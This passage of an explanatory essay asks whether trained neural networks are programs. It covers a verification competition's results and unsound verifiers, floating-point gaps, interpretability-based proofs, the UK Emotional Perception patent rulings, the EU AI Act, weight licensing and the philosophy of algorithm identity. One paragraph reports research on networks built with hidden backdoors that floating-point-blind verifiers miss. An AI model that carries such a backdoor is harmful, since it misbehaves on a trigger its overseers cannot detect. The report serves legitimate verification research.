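The sentence benchmark, whose networks are tiny, supplies nearly a third of the problems and raises the overall figure. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls from 93.8% to 90.9%. Difficulty depends on more than network size. The tool solved all 18 problems for the largest network but only 123 of 200 for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the problems for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change, whereas the transformer problems allow every pixel to change and leave out images that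 a simpler method could already verify. Even the largest network is small compared with a language model with billions of weights. A solved problem usually concerns one small region around one input, so 18 proofs about an image classifier cover almost none of the possible photographs.

The verifiers themselves make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, or claimed a violation without a valid example. Agate had 955 such answers, which its author attributes partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its examples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox two, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The rules deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give 10 for a right one.

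The true number of errors could be higher, because the organisers can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a violation or the answer was known in advance. On the vision transformers, ACT reported a proof for all 200 problems and received full marks, while no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed most of the images for which they could find a violation, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

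Rocq and Lean avoid most of this risk by having a relatively small program check each finished proof, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote it. Some network verifiers can also produce proofs for a separate program to check, and Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require this. Such checks matter more now that AI tools write verifiers too. Two people using Claude Code built Vibecheck over two months, and it came second, with 3,108 problems solved and no wrong answers.

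### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

Many verifiers treat a network as a formula over the real numbers, but the computer running it rounds almost every result, so a property proved for the formula may not hold for the running program. For example, a verifier could prove that a network computing (x + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ always outputs at least 0.1 for x between 0.1 and 1, but rounding makes the actual output 0.

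Ordinary networks don't contain such extreme numbers, but a much smaller rounding error can push an output over a limit if it is already very close. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a method by Jia and Rinard that searches for inputs where a proof that assumes real-number arithmetic fails in floating-point arithmetic. Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden backdoors, which make the network misbehave when it receives a certain trigger. Verifiers that ignore rounding cannot detect these backdoors.

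The competition has had this problem too. Its rules used to accept a counterexample if it satisfied the conditions to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

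A proof about the actual arithmetic would have to follow the order of every addition, but ONNX, the standard file format for networks in these competitions, doesn't record that order. On a busy server, the order can change from one request to the next. PyRAT, which came third, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Networks with whole-number weights and values avoid the problem because their sums don't depend on the order of addition, but they need different verification methods.

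Hand-written programs that use floating-point numbers have the same problem. Kernels mostly avoid it because they work with whole numbers and addresses. But proofs about code still depend on an accurate description of the machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official processor model that their own proof relied on.

### Verification as a programming language problem

Cordeiro and colleagues regard the rounding problem as one of several gaps between what people prove about a network and what they want to know. They argue that networks need specifications, as ordinary software does, and reject the traditional view that networks simply learn from data. No dataset can contain all the inputs that robustness covers, so someone has to state robustness as a separate requirement. They also argue that networks lack the support that programming languages give to other software.

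One of their complaints was about VNN-LIB, the language for stating properties in the competition. It had no formally defined meaning, could refer to only one network at a time, and needed a couple of thousand lines to express the one-line definition of robustness for a small image classifier. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can refer to several networks. Every main-track benchmark now includes a version written in it.

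There is also a gap between the things people care about and the numbers that represent them. An engineer may encode "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, but verifiers often allow every value from 0 to 1 because handling the two separately would be slower. They may then report a problem at 0.97, which stands for neither answer. Likewise, the proof above for the exclusive-or network covers inputs such as 0.07 and 0.95, which are not bits.

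Closing this gap takes a chain of proofs. For an aircraft, the first would show that the network satisfies a numerical property. The second would show what that property implies about real distances and speeds. The third would show that the whole control program is therefore safe. Neural network verifiers supply only the first proof. Cordeiro and colleagues would like a single language in which engineers could build the network, state what it should do and prove all three steps.

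Better specification languages would help more with networks used in aircraft than with networks that recognize cats. Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will receive in use, and that in most cases nobody can define these precisely. Specifications therefore usually cover a small region around each training example instead. A network could be robust in all of these regions and still fail on a photograph taken from an unusual angle.

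### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

The methods described so far treat the weights as numbers without meaning. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examines whether understanding how a network works makes it possible to write a shorter proof of its performance. The researchers trained small transformers, with one attention layer and no feed-forward network, to find the largest number in a list.

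One can always prove how accurate such a network is by running it on every possible list. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million, and each extra number multiplies the work by 64. Knowing the mechanism can reduce this work. The network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. If the weights guarantee that larger numbers always get enough extra attention, a proof can cover many lists at once by checking only the worst case for each possible maximum.

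*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form of the method, in which researchers write a verifier program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee or lengthen the computation, but it cannot make the guarantee false. The method therefore also tests explanations, and does so more strictly than ablation, because anything an explanation leaves out counts against it.

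The proofs became shorter with more understanding, and explanations that matched the network better gave tighter bounds. But the researchers could not shorten the part about copying the number to the output by much. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors. A trained network never follows its mechanism exactly, and the small deviations have no pattern that a proof could use. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and these worst cases add up from step to step even if the actual errors would mostly cancel out. Interval arithmetic had the same problem with the exclusive-or network, when it combined values of h1 and h2 that could never occur together. Splitting into two cases solved the problem there because h1 and h2 have an exact relationship.

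The researchers suggest that the solution may be to estimate how a network typically behaves instead of guaranteeing its behavior in the worst case. This might work for larger networks, but it would not rule out a rare input on which the network fails.

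## How the law has classified trained networks

Engineers can verify a network without deciding whether to call it a program, but British patent examiners have to decide, because the Patents Act 1977 denies patents to a program for a computer "as such". Between 2022 and 2026, the UK patent office and three courts had to decide whether this exclusion covers trained networks, in a case about a music recommender that a company called Emotional Perception AI wanted to patent.

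### A network that recommends music

Music websites usually recommend tracks of the same genre, or tracks that people with similar tastes have played. Emotional Perception wanted to recommend tracks that feel similar to a listener, whatever their genre. Mann (2023), in *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller-General of Patents*, describes how the company trained its network on pairs of tracks, each with a written description such as "happy" or "relaxing":

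1. A language network turns each description into a point in a space, where similar descriptions lie close together.
2. A second network receives measurable properties of the same two tracks, such as tone, speed and loudness, and gives each track a point in another space.
3. Backpropagation adjusts the second network's weights to bring the distance between its two points closer to the distance between the descriptions.

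Suppose the two descriptions are 0.2 apart, but the second network puts the tracks 0.7 apart. Training then changes the weights to bring the tracks closer together. After many pairs, the engineers freeze the weights. The network can now place a song that nobody has described, and the system sends the user other tracks near it.

The exclusion does not rule out all patents on software. An English court had allowed one on a computer method for designing drill bits, for example. Under a test that UK courts had followed since 2006, known as Aerotel, an examiner identified what the inventor had added to human knowledge and asked whether it was technical and lay outside the excluded categories. If a trained network was not a program, the exclusion for programs did not apply at all. If it was one, the company had to show that better song recommendations were a technical achievement. The answer changed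 twice:

| Decision | Is the trained network a program? | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Patent office, June 2022 | Yes | Application refused |
| High Court, November 2023 | No | Appeal allowed |
| Court of Appeal, July 2024 | Yes, its weights are | Refusal restored |
| Supreme Court, February 2026 | Yes, the whole network is | Refusal set aside, application sent back |

The patent office's hearing officer reasoned that a programmer defines the problem and the training method, and that the network only builds a model within those limits. He also thought that sending people songs they were likely to enjoy was a subjective benefit, not a technical one.

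### The High Court and the missing programmer

After the hearing, Mann realised that neither side had clearly said what the computer was and where the program was, and asked both for written answers. Engineers can build a network as a dedicated electronic device or run it as software on an ordinary computer. In its answer, the patent office conceded that the device version contains no program.

Mann assumed this was because the device doesn't follow instructions that a human laid down in advance. He saw no reason to treat the software version differently: "It is not implementing code given to it by a human." Ordinary code runs underneath the network, but he regarded the network as operating at a different level. The company accepted that training involved a program, but it was not trying to patent that program.

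This reasoning relies on a real difference between writing code and training weights. But it was a fragile ruling on what a program is, because it started from a concession that Mann chose not to examine. It still led the UK Intellectual Property Office to announce a change in how examiners would treat networks, published eight days later in *Examination of patent applications involving artificial neural networks (ANN)* (2023).

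### The Court of Appeal and the weights

On appeal, the patent office argued instead that the weights are the program. The company replied that a program is a series of "if-then" statements written by a human programmer, who must first understand the problem and its solution. It said its network had found a solution that no programmer could have written down, and that people usually cannot work out how such a network reaches its answers, even after training.

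In *Comptroller-General of Patents v Emotional Perception AI Limited*, Birss (2024) defined a computer as a machine that processes information and a program as a set of instructions for a computer to do something. He found no reason to add the company's conditions. Compilers produce machine code that no human writes, so a program does not need a human author, and how it was created is irrelevant. A program also does not need to be changeable, since the chip in a washing machine runs one that nobody can alter.

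Under the decision, a program also doesn't have to consist of "if-then" statements. The patent attorneys Boult Wade Tennant found this unsurprising, because many styles of programming don't use them. The line of Python that copies the exclusive-or network's arithmetic contains no "if" either.

Birss argued that, on a given machine, a different set of weights makes the machine process information differently, as when changing two weights makes a network compute "and" instead of exclusive-or. He also pointed out that engineers can copy the weights from a trained network into an untrained one with the same architecture, which can then do the task without being trained itself. People install ordinary software in much the same way.

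Birss decided that the exclusion applied. He then agreed with the hearing officer that what makes one song a better recommendation than another is a matter of aesthetics, and the company lost.

### Critics who call the weights data

Hannah Yee-Fen Lim, a law professor at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, argued that the court had misunderstood the technology. NTU's *When Courts Misunderstand AI in the Age of Neural Networks* (2025) summarises her two objections. The first is that a network is a mathematical model, not a machine, because like code on an unused USB drive, it does nothing until hardware runs it. The second is that weights are values that result from a computation, not commands to a machine. In some devices the weights exist only as resistors or electrical currents, which look nothing like lines of code.

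Two professional bodies, the Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys and the IP Federation, made a similar case to the Supreme Court. They compared a network to a function that maps inputs to outputs and described the weights as data used to compute it.

The USB comparison supports Lim's first objection but weakens her second, because code on an unused drive is still a program even though it is not a machine. The resistors don't settle the matter either, since manufacturers can also build ordinary programs permanently into a circuit.

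The claim that weights are data is harder to answer. Birss's argument that different weights produce different behaviour does not refute it by itself, because the same is true of ordinary data. A payroll program also gives different results if someone changes the tax rate, which programmers would normally call data. Weights differ from the tax rate only in degree. The tax rate affects a single step of a calculation that the code describes in full, while the weights determine almost everything that distinguishes one network from another with the same architecture.

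### The Supreme Court and the whole network

Briggs and Leggatt (2026), writing for a unanimous court of five judges in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*, accepted part of this criticism. They found Birss's definition of a computer too broad because it would include smoke detectors and old-fashioned jukeboxes. They limited the term to machines that perform computations, but rejected the company's proposal to limit it to machines with a conventional processor, because that would exclude the analogue computers of the past and the quantum computers now in development.

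They also agreed that a network is an abstract model. The same network can run on an ordinary processor, a reconfigurable chip or a device built for it, and gives the same outputs on each. The company had called the software version an emulation, as if the device were the real network, but the judges rejected this distinction.

This did not help the company, since a program is abstract too. Briggs and Leggatt defined a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data in a desired way. On their view, the machine that runs a network is the computer, and the network is the program.

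Unlike Birss, they counted the whole network as the program, because the weights alone do not determine what the machine does. The output also depends on how many units there are, how they connect and which function each one applies. For example, if an engineer keeps all nine numbers in the exclusive-or network but removes the ReLU functions, the output becomes (x + y) − 2(x + y − 1), or 2 − x − y. For the input (0,0), the network then gives 2 instead of 0.

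This version of the argument is stronger than Birss's. It is odd to call −2 an instruction, but "multiply h2 by −2 and add the result to h1" clearly is one, and the architecture specifies everything in it except the −2. Critics can still say that the instruction is to multiply and that −2 is the data, but they would have to say the same about the constants in any hand-written formula, which people ordinarily count as part of the program.

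Briggs and Leggatt also argued that an ordinary computer can work only by executing instructions. This disproves the company's claim that a network involves no stored instructions, even on an ordinary computer. It does not refute Lim and the professional bodies, who never denied that running a network takes code.

According to the judgment, freezing the weights in hardware makes no difference to whether a network is a program. In a 1991 case, an applicant had put instructions permanently into read-only memory, and the Court of Appeal held that they were still a program. It is also irrelevant that a network's units work in parallel, since conventional computers often do several things at once.

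Briggs and Leggatt agreed with Birss that there is no legal reason to distinguish instructions created by a computer from those created by a person. They added that the initial network and the training data fully determine the final weights, even if no human could predict them. This is not always exactly true, because rounding can make two training runs diverge. But their conclusion doesn't depend on it, since a program written by another program is still a program, even if random numbers were used to write it.

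### Why the company won anyway

The company lost the argument about programs but won its appeal, because the Supreme Court also replaced the Aerotel test with the "any hardware" approach of the European Patent Office (EPO). Under that approach, a claim that involves any physical hardware is not a claim to a program "as such". Emotional Perception's claim passed easily because it included a database, a communications network and a user's device.

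Briggs and Leggatt called this a very low hurdle. An examiner must next set aside features that do not contribute to the invention's technical character and ask whether what remains is new and inventive. The judges had heard too little argument about this stage to carry it out themselves, so they sent the application back to the patent office. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026) set out the new practice in July. The law firm CMS's *UK patent practice note about search and examination* reports that an examiner has since reassessed the application and that the office expected to set a hearing date soon.

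### Networks as mathematical methods

European patent law also excludes mathematical methods, and the European Patent Office (EPO) usually puts neural networks in that category. In *T 0702/20 (Sparsely connected neural network/MITSUBISHI)* (2022), an EPO board of appeal held that a neural network defines a class of mathematical functions, which the law excludes as such. A network can still count towards a patent if it solves a technical problem, for example after training on specific data for a specific technical task. *Mathematical methods*, in the EPO's guidelines for examiners, likewise describes networks as abstract and mathematical, whether or not they can be trained.

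According to Carpmaels' *Future of AI patentability discussed at UK's highest court* (2025), a law firm's report of the Supreme Court hearing, the UK office prefers the label "program" and the EPO prefers "mathematical method". The labels are compatible. Birss quotes the EPO board as saying that a neural network relates to both, and he thought the weights would be a mathematical method even if they were not a program.

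Calling networks mathematical does little to distinguish them from hand-written programs, because a sorting program also computes a mathematical function. The company made a similar point in the High Court, arguing that every computer program is mathematical because it relies on combinations of 0s and 1s.

### What the ruling can settle

The invention stayed the same while its classification changed from program to non-program and back, because of the patent office's arguments and the way judges read a phrase in a treaty signed in 1973. Briggs and Leggatt read the phrase broadly partly because patent law has to accommodate new technology. Their ruling therefore determines how UK examiners must treat networks, but it does not settle for computer scientists which differences between programs matter for other purposes.

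Some of the judges' reasoning is useful outside patent law. Anyone who argues that a trained network can't be a program because no person wrote it has to explain why the output of a compiler is one. But the judges' comparison with compilers leaves out that whoever wrote the source code has already decided what the machine code should do, while training examples don't settle what the network should do for most inputs. Courts can ignore this difference in patent cases, but anyone trying to prove that a network meets a specification has to account for it.

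### The line in the EU AI Act

Other rules do depend on where a system's behaviour comes from. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on suppliers and users of AI systems, so it must distinguish these systems from ordinary software. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12, in the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It describes the ability to derive models or algorithms from data as part of what distinguishes AI systems.

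Mann drew a similar distinction, which the higher courts rejected. Under the recital, the hand-written exclusive-or program that runs a staircase light is ordinary software. A network compiled from a RASP program presumably would be too, even though it has weights, because a person defined all its rules.

The boundary does not exactly match the one between trained networks and hand-written programs. Recital 12 also covers systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines give the example of early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which used knowledge that specialists supplied by hand. The guidelines also exclude some very simple systems that learn from data, such as one that always predicts a share's average past price.

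If an AI agent such as Claude writes a sorting program, the exclusion in recital 12 does not literally cover it, because natural persons have not defined all its rules. But that origin alone does not make the program an AI system under the Act. It must still meet the definition in Article 3, and it doesn't, because it follows fixed steps instead of inferring how to produce its output.

### Source code or binary

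Open-source licences make a different distinction, based on what people need to change a program. The GNU General Public License, which covers the Linux kernel, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". Any other form is object code, such as a compiled binary. Someone who distributes a binary under this licence must also make the source available, because a user with only the binary can run the program but can hardly change it.

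It is unclear which side of this line weights fall on. Karpathy's comparison of training to compiling would make them a binary. But developers who want to change a large model usually fine-tune its existing weights, because retraining from scratch would cost far more. Even the company that made the model often does this, whereas few programmers would edit a binary if they had the source.

The Apache License 2.0, under which many developers release weights, defines source form as the preferred form for making modifications and object form as "any form resulting from mechanical transformation or translation of a Source form". Weights arguably meet both definitions, which makes them hard to classify as one or the other.

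The Open Source Initiative's AI definition treats the preferred form as a combination of the weights, the code, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data themselves, partly because developers cannot legally share some kinds, such as medical records. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objected in October 2024 that the public cannot reproduce a system without its training data. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GNU licence, said the same month that it would not call a machine-learning application free unless its training data were also free.

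Whether weights count as source code also depends on the change someone wants to make. To give a chatbot a more formal tone, a developer needs only the weights and some new examples. To find out what the model would be like if it had never read a certain book, the developer needs the original data and a new training run. Anyone who wants the exclusive-or network to compute "and" instead can type in two new numbers, so for that purpose its weights are as good as source code. If model editing ever became equally precise for large networks, there would be a much stronger case for calling their weights source code, even though the files would be the same as before.

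## What would make them one kind of object or two

The UK Supreme Court counts a trained network as a program, while the EU's AI Act puts it in a different category from most ordinary software. Both can be right, because the two rules have different purposes. Philosophers and computer scientists have looked for more general standards for deciding when two programs are the same kind of thing. Five objects show how differently these standards sort programs:

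- the hand-written exclusive-or, `int(x != y)`
- the same logic compiled into weights
- the trained network that adds modulo 113
- a large language model
- a decision tree learned from examples

The comparison can be compiled into a network with two hidden units, ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x). The first outputs 1 when only x is 1, the second when only y is 1, and both output 0 when the bits match. This network follows the comparison more closely than the earlier exclusive-or network, which counted the ones. For x = y = 0.5, it outputs 0, as the comparison does, but the counting network outputs 1.

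### A learned program that people can read

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. A learning procedure searches labelled examples for the question that best separates the results, splits the examples accordingly, and repeats the search in each group. It normally doesn't use gradient descent. From the four cases of exclusive-or, it can produce this tree:

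- If x is 1, answer 0 when y is 1 and 1 when y is 0.
- If x is 0, answer 1 when y is 1 and 0 when y is 0.

Learning from examples does not by itself make a program opaque. Nobody writes the rules in a learned decision tree, but anyone can read and edit them. *Is deep learning a new kind of programming* mentions decision trees for this reason. People can see how a tree reaches its decision, whereas it is unclear what understanding a deep network would involve. Size still matters, since engineers often average the results of hundreds of large trees, and hardly anyone could follow such a combination.

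### Sameness of function and of algorithm

If programs belong together when they compute the same function, then the hand-written, compiled and tree versions of exclusive-or form one group, because they give the same output for any input bits. The modular-addition network belongs with the Python line `(a + b) % 113`. A language model is grouped only with copies of itself. This standard is clear, but it separates the two Python lines, so it can't explain what hand-written programs have in common.

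Whether two programs express the same algorithm also depends on their method. In 2001 the logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs, even in different languages, express the same algorithm. Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such definition is possible.

One reason is that competent people disagree. People use the name "Euclid's algorithm" for three procedures that find the largest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. Most textbooks now divide and keep the remainder, which for 1000 and 10 takes one division instead of 99 subtractions. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple instead of the remainder. For 987 and 610, it takes eight divisions instead of fourteen because it skips six of the remainders that the textbook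 version goes through.

The answer also depends on what someone wants to do with the program. Suppose program Q rewrites a text and program P processes the result. A computer can run Q once and store the whole rewritten text, which is fast but takes memory. It can also run Q again whenever P needs another character and keep only that character, which takes little memory but far more time. Someone programming a very small device would consider these different algorithms, while someone with time and memory to spare may consider the choice a detail.

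The third difficulty is that small differences add up. If A is the same algorithm as B, and B is the same as C, then A should be the same as C. Blass and colleagues test this with a method for putting exam papers in alphabetical order. A teacher divides the papers into piles, sorts each pile by inserting one paper at a time in its place, and then merges the piles. A slight change in the size of the piles hardly seems to create a new algorithm. But the method is mergesort when each pile has one paper and insertion sort when all the papers are in one pile, and everyone regards those as different algorithms.

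Another of their examples is a decision tree with 63 questions on six levels, so any one input requires answering only six of them. A different program could answer all 63 questions first and then look up the result in a table with 2⁶³ rows. Other programs could answer the first k questions together and the rest one at a time, as needed. When k is 1 the program is an ordinary tree, and when k is 63 it is the table. Raising k by one seems a minor change, so there is no obvious break between ordinary branching code and a program that, like a forward pass, does the same work on every input.

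Some philosophers define sameness of algorithm anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Giuseppe Primiero counts two programs as the same algorithm if the abstract machines that run them are bisimilar, meaning each can match every step the other takes. This definition is precise, but it counts Euclid's subtraction method and the modern division method as different algorithms if each division is one step. Murfet and Troiani's curvature can also distinguish programs with identical outputs, but it depends on the choice of universal machine. Such definitions work once someone has chosen what counts as a step. Gurevich and Huggins's *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder* (1998) had already concluded that the observer makes this choice.

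This may explain part of the argument over whether the modular-addition network uses the Clock or the Pizza method. Researchers need to know exactly how the network combines two points on a circle if they want to prove how accurate it is, but they can ignore that step and treat the two methods as one if they only want to know why a handful of frequencies is enough.

Even the function a program computes can depend on how people read its symbols. The encyclopedia describes an example by the philosopher Mark Sprevak, in which one program adds Arabic numerals and another adds Roman numerals. We can see that both programs add only if we interpret their symbols as numbers. The networks that multiply modulo a prime are similar, because they turn out to be adding once researchers relabel each number by its exponent.

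By any reasonable definition, a Python program that copies a network's arithmetic step by step uses the same algorithm as the network. Classifying by algorithm therefore groups some hand-written programs with some trained networks, regardless of whether a person planned the algorithm or gradient descent found it. Nobody can yet classify a large language model this way, because most of the methods it uses are unknown.

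### Petricek's argument from operations

Petricek's question came out of PROGRAMme, a research project on what a computer program is. Many people feel that training a program produces a different kind of program than writing one by hand, yet in both cases a machine executes a series of instructions. To describe the difference, Petricek borrowed an idea from the American physicist Percy Bridgman.

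According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman studied matter at pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, where all existing gauges failed. Having to invent new ways of measuring pressure made him wonder whether a concept means anything where nobody can measure it. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, the length people measure with a ruler and the distance astronomers calculate from light are strictly two concepts.

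Petricek's example is temperature. Mercury boils at 356.7 °C, so a mercury thermometer is useless in a pottery kiln. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood instead put small clay cylinders in the kiln and measured how much they shrank. His scale began at red heat, with copper melting at 27 degrees and gold at 32. His degrees were hard to convert to Fahrenheit because there was no range in which both methods worked. Wedgwood's own table put the melting point of silver at 4,717 °F, but it is 1,763 °F.

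Petricek then treats running, making, understanding and verifying as the operations that give the concept of a program its meaning. Running is nearly the same for both kinds of program, but making is plainly different. For understanding and verifying, Petricek relies partly on Boge and Grünke's comparison of simulations with machine learning. The programmer of a simulation writes every line and sets every constant, so someone knows, or once knew, what each is for. Explaining a weight would mean going back through the whole training process. An engineer verifying a network can prove that the software multiplies and adds the weights correctly, but proving anything about what the network does with its inputs is much harder.

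Petricek also points to the number of paths that information can take through a network. The exclusive-or network has four, because each of two inputs can pass through either of two hidden units. Each additional layer of two units doubles the number. Petricek contrasts this with ordinary programs, in which adding a class, a unit of organisation in many languages, doesn't multiply the data dependencies. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because ten independent "if" statements in a row already allow 1,024 routes through a program. Programmers cope because they can usually understand each statement separately, which is often impossible with a hidden unit.

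Applied to the five objects, the four operations give the following results:

| Object | Running | Making | Understanding | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written exclusive-or | A comparison | A person wrote the rule | Easy | Four inputs to check |
| Compiled exclusive-or | Fixed arithmetic | A person wrote the rule, a compiler set the weights | Easy with the source | Four inputs to check |
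| Modular-addition network | Fixed arithmetic | Gradient descent | Mostly possible, after years of research | 12,769 inputs to check |
| Large language model | Fixed arithmetic, repeated for each token | Gradient descent | Possible for small parts | No full specification |
| Learned decision tree for exclusive-or | A series of questions | A learning procedure | Easy | Four inputs to check |

Only the column for making separates the trained objects from the others. It groups the tree with the networks, though the tree is closer to hand-written code in every other column. The language model differs most from the rest, but the modular-addition network is no harder to verify completely than an ordinary function with 12,769 inputs. The objects therefore differ to varying degrees across the operations, rather than dividing into written and trained.

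### Operations that work for both

Bridgman allowed scientists to keep one name for two measurements if their results agreed wherever both could be used. Petricek similarly ends by asking whether the same ways of making, understanding and verifying programs could work for both hand-written code and machine learning. In 2020 Petricek did not expect such methods soon, but imagined an interactive, machine-assisted way of programming that covered both.

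Some of what would make networks and programs one kind of object now exists. A developer can describe a task in plain language, receive either code from an AI agent or weights from Program-as-Weights, then correct the description and try again. Program-as-Weights calls its files the same kind of object as Python modules with this sort of everyday use in mind. Interval arithmetic can prove limits on the output of a network or of a line of Python that does the same sums. Huang and colleagues compared the predictions of each decompiled program with those of the original network, which is close to what Bridgman wanted because it tests two descriptions where both apply.

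The overlap is small, however. Decompilation has worked only on networks with a few layers, and complete verification needs a complete specification. These operations work on hand-written programs and small networks, but not yet on a whole language model.

### Too many kinds of program

The usual objection to Bridgman is that his view produces too many concepts. The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in 1966 that it would leave science with countless concepts of length and temperature, although one of science's aims is to describe many phenomena with a few connected ideas. Bridgman himself gave an example that illustrates the problem when he asked whether the length of a moving streetcar might depend on how the person with the measuring stick jumped aboard.

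Programs would split into several kinds in the same way. Petricek accepts one such split, saying that large programs could reasonably count as a different kind from small ones. Proving seL4 correct, for example, took very different methods from proving the parity loop correct. Petricek may be right that computer scientists pay too little attention to this change of scale, but if size alone creates a new kind, hand-written programs are already several kinds, and "trained networks are a different kind" is a much less striking claim.

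What people can do with a network can also change while the network stays the same. Nobody could explain the modular-addition network until researchers found the circles, and then people could explain most of it. Its weights hadn't changed, so it would be odd to say that it had become a different kind of object.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with the further objection that nobody could ask whether a measurement was valid if the measurement defined the concept. Researchers do ask this about networks. The 2023 ablations supported the Clock account, but later work cast doubt on its middle step. If understanding a network only meant performing those tests, researchers would have had nothing left to dispute.

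Bridgman later admitted that his statement about meaning went too far when people took it out of context. He more cautiously advised showing that two measurements concern the same thing instead of assuming it. If we follow that advice, Petricek's four operations are good evidence about how programs differ, but they don't necessarily settle how many kinds there are.

### Programs as things made for a purpose

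A technical artefact, as philosophers use the term, is an object that people make for a purpose. A screwdriver, for example, has the function of turning screws and a structure of metal and plastic that lets it do so. Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, counts programs as technical artefacts, although a program's structure need not be physical.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this approach as a series of levels. For example, someone wants a staircase light that two switches can control. A specification states that the light is on exactly when the switches differ. An algorithm gives a method for meeting the specification, source code expresses the algorithm, machine code translates the source code, and a processor executes the machine code. Each level implements the one above and is correct if it does what that level requires.

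A specification differs from a mere description because it sets the standard the program must meet. When a program doesn't match its specification, the programmer usually changes the program, whereas a scientist whose weather model doesn't match the weather changes the model. People also revise specifications that turn out to be impossible or not what the customer wanted.

The philosophers Nicola Angius and Alessio Plebe think that trained networks don't fit this picture. They contrast coding with the practice of curating the data from which a network learns, and make three claims:

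- What a trained network does depends much more on the choice of data than on the algorithms in the model, and those algorithms don't follow a specification as code does.
- A trained network is not an implementation, on any available definition that bases functions on people's intentions.
- Nobody can judge a trained network correct or incorrect, only more or less valid in experiments.

### Data and function

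The claim about data fits large language models, whose architectures can be similar even when they have learned very different things. But data alone do not always determine the function. The modular-addition network went from memorising to adding while its training data stayed the same, partly because the training method included weight decay.

Exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs x and y is 1, gives a smaller example. If a tree-learning procedure splits the four cases by either x or y, each group still has one 0 and one 1, so the split seems useless. Two procedures can therefore learn different functions from the same data. One that stops when no split seems to help will return the same answer for every input, while one that keeps splitting will find the correct tree.

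### Implementation without a planned method

The modular-addition network is also a problem for Angius and Plebe's claim about implementation. Nanda and colleagues knew exactly which function they wanted before training began. In that sense they intended the network to add, just as a programmer intends `(a + b) % 113` to add. But nobody planned the algorithm that connects this specification to the working weights. Researchers had to discover afterwards that it uses circles. Angius and Plebe's claim is therefore convincing for the algorithm but not for the network as a whole.

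*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) takes the opposite view. It treats deep networks as mechanisms with purposes, built from organised parts that each have a function, because people design computing systems to manipulate digits according to rules and networks do this. But a network with random weights manipulates digits just as well, so we need a more specific reason to think that a hidden unit has a purpose of its own.

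An evolutionary theory of functions suggests a possible answer. On this theory, chairs are for sitting because that is why people kept copying earlier chairs. *Bias and Miscomputation* (Manganini, 2026) discusses a proposal to explain machine learning this way, with weights that start out random and are then shaped by training, testing and use. The weight of −2 on h2 could have the function of cancelling the 2 in h1 because gradient descent moved it there to reduce an error. On this view, parts of a network can have functions that nobody intended. But those functions are a weak basis for trusting the network on new inputs, since what worked on past inputs may not work on them.

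Hand-written programs don't always get their functions from their designers either. Buda and Primiero (2024), in *A Pragmatic Theory of Computational Artefacts*, argue that some of the ways people use software undermine the idea of a specification that is independent of the program. Manganini illustrates their theory with traffic lights whose designer considered only cars. A fault keeps one light red for a few extra seconds, so both lights are red at once. Pedestrians start to cross in the gap and come to rely on it. The designer may eventually add the delay to the specification. According to the theory, a program works correctly when the ways different people use it, and what they ask of it, are compatible.

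Manganini extends this theory to trained networks, which could give them functions on the same terms as hand-written programs. The theory suits a tool with a settled use, such as a music recommender. The function of a general language model is harder to identify, because people use the same model for conflicting purposes.

Manganini also has a more radical reason to doubt that designers' intentions fix a program's function, based on a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke's sceptic denies that anything about the person settles which one they meant. A specification consists of symbols, so the same doubt applies to what its author meant by them. Few programmers will accept that nobody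 can mean addition by a plus sign. But if the argument works, intentions don't fix the function of hand-written code either, and Angius and Plebe can't use them to distinguish it from trained networks.

A less drastic version of the puzzle applies only to training. The pairs used to train the modular-addition network fit both modular addition and a table that is wrong for every other pair. The network's makers could say which they wanted because they had a rule as well as the examples. People training a network to recognise cats have no such rule to settle whether a disputed photograph shows one.

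### Correctness without a definition

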